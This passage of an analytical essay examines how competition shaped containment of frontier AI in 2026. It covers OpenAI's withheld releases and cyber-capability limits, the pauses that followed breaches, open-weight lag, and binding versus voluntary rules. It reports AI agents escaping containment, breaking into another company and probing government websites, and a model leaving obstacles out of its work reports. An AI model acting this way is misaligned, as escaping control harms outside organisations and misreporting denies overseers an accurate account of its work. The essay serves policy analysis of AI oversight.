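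Scrapping the release was probably a moderate loss for OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale only since September, so the company gave up an upgrade but kept its place in the market. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra followed nearly two months later, days before Anthropic was due to list its shares. The timing doesn't prove that OpenAI hurried, because in a close race a company's release will nearly always fall shortly before or after something important happens at its rival.

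Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that in tests, GPT-6.2 Astra left obstacles it had encountered out of its work reports more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Poor reporting to users was one of the two reasons for withholding GPT-6.1, yet its replacement is worse in this respect than the model already on sale. It may still be better than GPT-6.1, since OpenAI compared it with GPT-6. OpenAI says it is investigating the omissions, but it released the model before it understood them.

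OpenAI has been stricter about hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model with Critical cyber ability, meaning it can, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the public could use the model at launch for defensive work such as reviewing code, but it refused to write attacks. OpenAI gave the more advanced abilities to a small group of testers first.

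OpenAI tightened these limits for GPT-6.2, although it could have relaxed them to please customers. In an internal test on recent browser flaws, the new Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for the old one. Infobae reports that OpenAI responded with stricter default limits, and that the company admits they make the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra, even for permitted security work. The competition argument doesn't easily explain why a company would knowingly make a new product worse at something its customers want.

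OpenAI may accept these limits because misuse of this kind could be traced back to it quickly, and could bring lawsuits or another government order. A developer bears a larger share of the harm from a hacking scandal than from a slow loss of control that harms everybody. If this is OpenAI's reason, its acceptance of the limits is weak evidence of how it would treat risks that no customer, court or journalist would notice.

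### Restraint after failure

Most of the pauses came after something had gone wrong. OpenAI told Axios that its August measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). It did have another reason for caution, because on 7 August it concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, which had played no part in the attack.

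The earlier warnings count against this explanation. OpenAI's staff had noticed parts of the problem in May, June and early July, but the two-week pause came only after the agents had broken into another company and that company had announced the attack. Staff may have misunderstood the earlier signs rather than ignored them to save time.

The September pause fits the pattern less well. OpenAI says it began on 20 September, the day of the escape and several days before the public heard about it. The Associated Press instead reported that it came hours after OpenAI disclosed that agents had probed US government websites. If OpenAI's dates are right, a failure the public didn't know about was enough to stop training. But the company was already under intense scrutiny, and it might not have reacted so quickly a year earlier.

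Developers showed some of this restraint before any public failure. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview in April, three months before the first breaches became public. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 because of its own tests, and nobody has reported the model harming an outside organisation.

Anthropic paused some work over the summer even though in February it had dropped its pledge to pause development. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, said that the company had halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk training environments. Its own models' breaches were public by then. These measures were much smaller than the pause in development that the old policy described.

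OpenAI and Anthropic also had breaches to explain in the same summer, so neither fell far behind the other by slowing down. This resembles Fudenberg and Koh's result that firms may keep to a slower pace if each can see the other doing so. A harder test of whether companies keep their restrictions would be a year in which one had a serious failure and its closest rival had none.

At least one developer accepted delays in 2026 while rivals continued, so competition doesn't rule out every delay. The evidence does support well a weaker claim, that competition limits the delays developers will accept. The delays lasted weeks, covered part of the work, and ended when the company itself decided they should. Nobody has yet seen a leading developer stop for six months because it couldn't contain its models.

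### How much time open-weight models allow

Even a developer that kept every restriction would have limited control over the technology, because others publish models that anyone can run. An open-weight model comes without its developer's sandbox, network filters or monitoring. Whoever downloads it decides whether to add these controls, and can train the model further to remove its refusals. The developer can't withdraw the model after releasing it.

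Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models reach a given level of general ability about four months after the best closed models, based on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. The UK AI Security Institute estimates a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks, which matter more for containment because they test skills closer to those an agent would need to break out.

If the institute's estimate holds, open-weight models should, between August and November 2026, reach the cyber ability that Mythos Preview had in April. They should reach the cyber ability of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, between January and April 2027. These are rough projections from past progress. An open-weight model can also match a closed one on a benchmark but do worse at long, unfamiliar tasks, particularly if its developers trained it with the benchmark in mind.

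The lag also gives a sense of what a pause costs. OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total. If all its work had stopped for that long, it would have lost about a fifth of a four-month lead over open-weight models:

25 days / 120 days ≈ 21%

The actual loss was smaller because much of the work continued. But a complete stop lasting a year would use up three times the lead over open-weight models, unless their developers slowed down too. The closest rival with closed models is probably less than four months behind, so competition from that company would begin to do harm sooner.

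Closed developers also help competitors catch up when they sell access to their models, because competitors can train their own models on the outputs, a practice called distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI both take measures against unauthorised distillation. Keeping a model from the public for longer might therefore increase competitors' lag as well as delay misuse of the model itself.

Containment by one developer is still useful. OpenAI's offline training protects other people's servers from OpenAI's agents now, regardless of what others release later. A few months' delay also helps if defenders use it to fix flaws, as Mozilla did with Firefox. But one company's containment can't permanently protect against a dangerous ability that others will soon give away. Data filtering is a partial exception, because copies of the model also lack the filtered knowledge, at least until someone trains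 them on the right text.

### Which rules bind, and which require containment

A rule that applied to every developer would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of being careful. Several rules and agreements now cover advanced AI, but only some are binding.

| Rule | Does it bind? | Main content | Does it require containment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Not specifically |
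| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Yes | Testing, reducing serious risks, reporting incidents and cybersecurity | Not by name, but regulators could demand it |
| Illinois's audit law | Yes | Audits of AI developers | Not directly |
| US–China dialogue | No | Talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents | No |

Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House accord on 29 September (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding". A company could satisfy it whether its internal controls include strong sandboxes or barely mention them.

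The accord might still help. An outside auditor who finds a weak barrier gives directors a reason to act, and a public promise makes it more embarrassing to do nothing. These pressures are strongest when a company fears bad publicity. They would do less to stop a company from quietly reconnecting a training cluster, because outsiders might never hear about it.

Illinois requires audits by law, so a developer can't drop them when they become inconvenient. But if auditors check a company against its own safety plan, a careful company with a strict plan could fail while a careless one with a vague plan passes. Such an audit would be useful for showing whether the company follows its plan, but it wouldn't establish that the company's agents are well contained.

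The European Union has the strongest powers. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and it can restrict a model's sale in the EU.

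Regulators could use those powers to demand stronger containment, for example if they decided that an agent's weak network limits created a serious risk. The Act doesn't require a model to be trained offline or run in a virtual machine, and a law that did might soon be out of date. The Act's cybersecurity requirement mainly helps stop outsiders from stealing or tampering with a model, which is a different problem from containing the model itself.

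A larger gap is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The experimental model behind most of the Hugging Face attack might therefore fall outside the Act, even though models in development often run with fewer safeguards than finished products.

The US–China dialogue is the only item in the table that involves both leading AI powers. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the two governments had agreed to talks and an incident channel, with another exchange due by November. The channel doesn't make it less likely that an agent will escape, but if one escaped in one country and attacked computers in the other, a quick explanation might stop officials from thinking the attack was deliberate.

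The ten practices that US government bodies published in October give more specific advice on containment, but they are also voluntary. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could lead to a binding requirement, because the state is asking for an injunction and a court could order the company to maintain particular barriers. Such an order would not apply to OpenAI's rivals.
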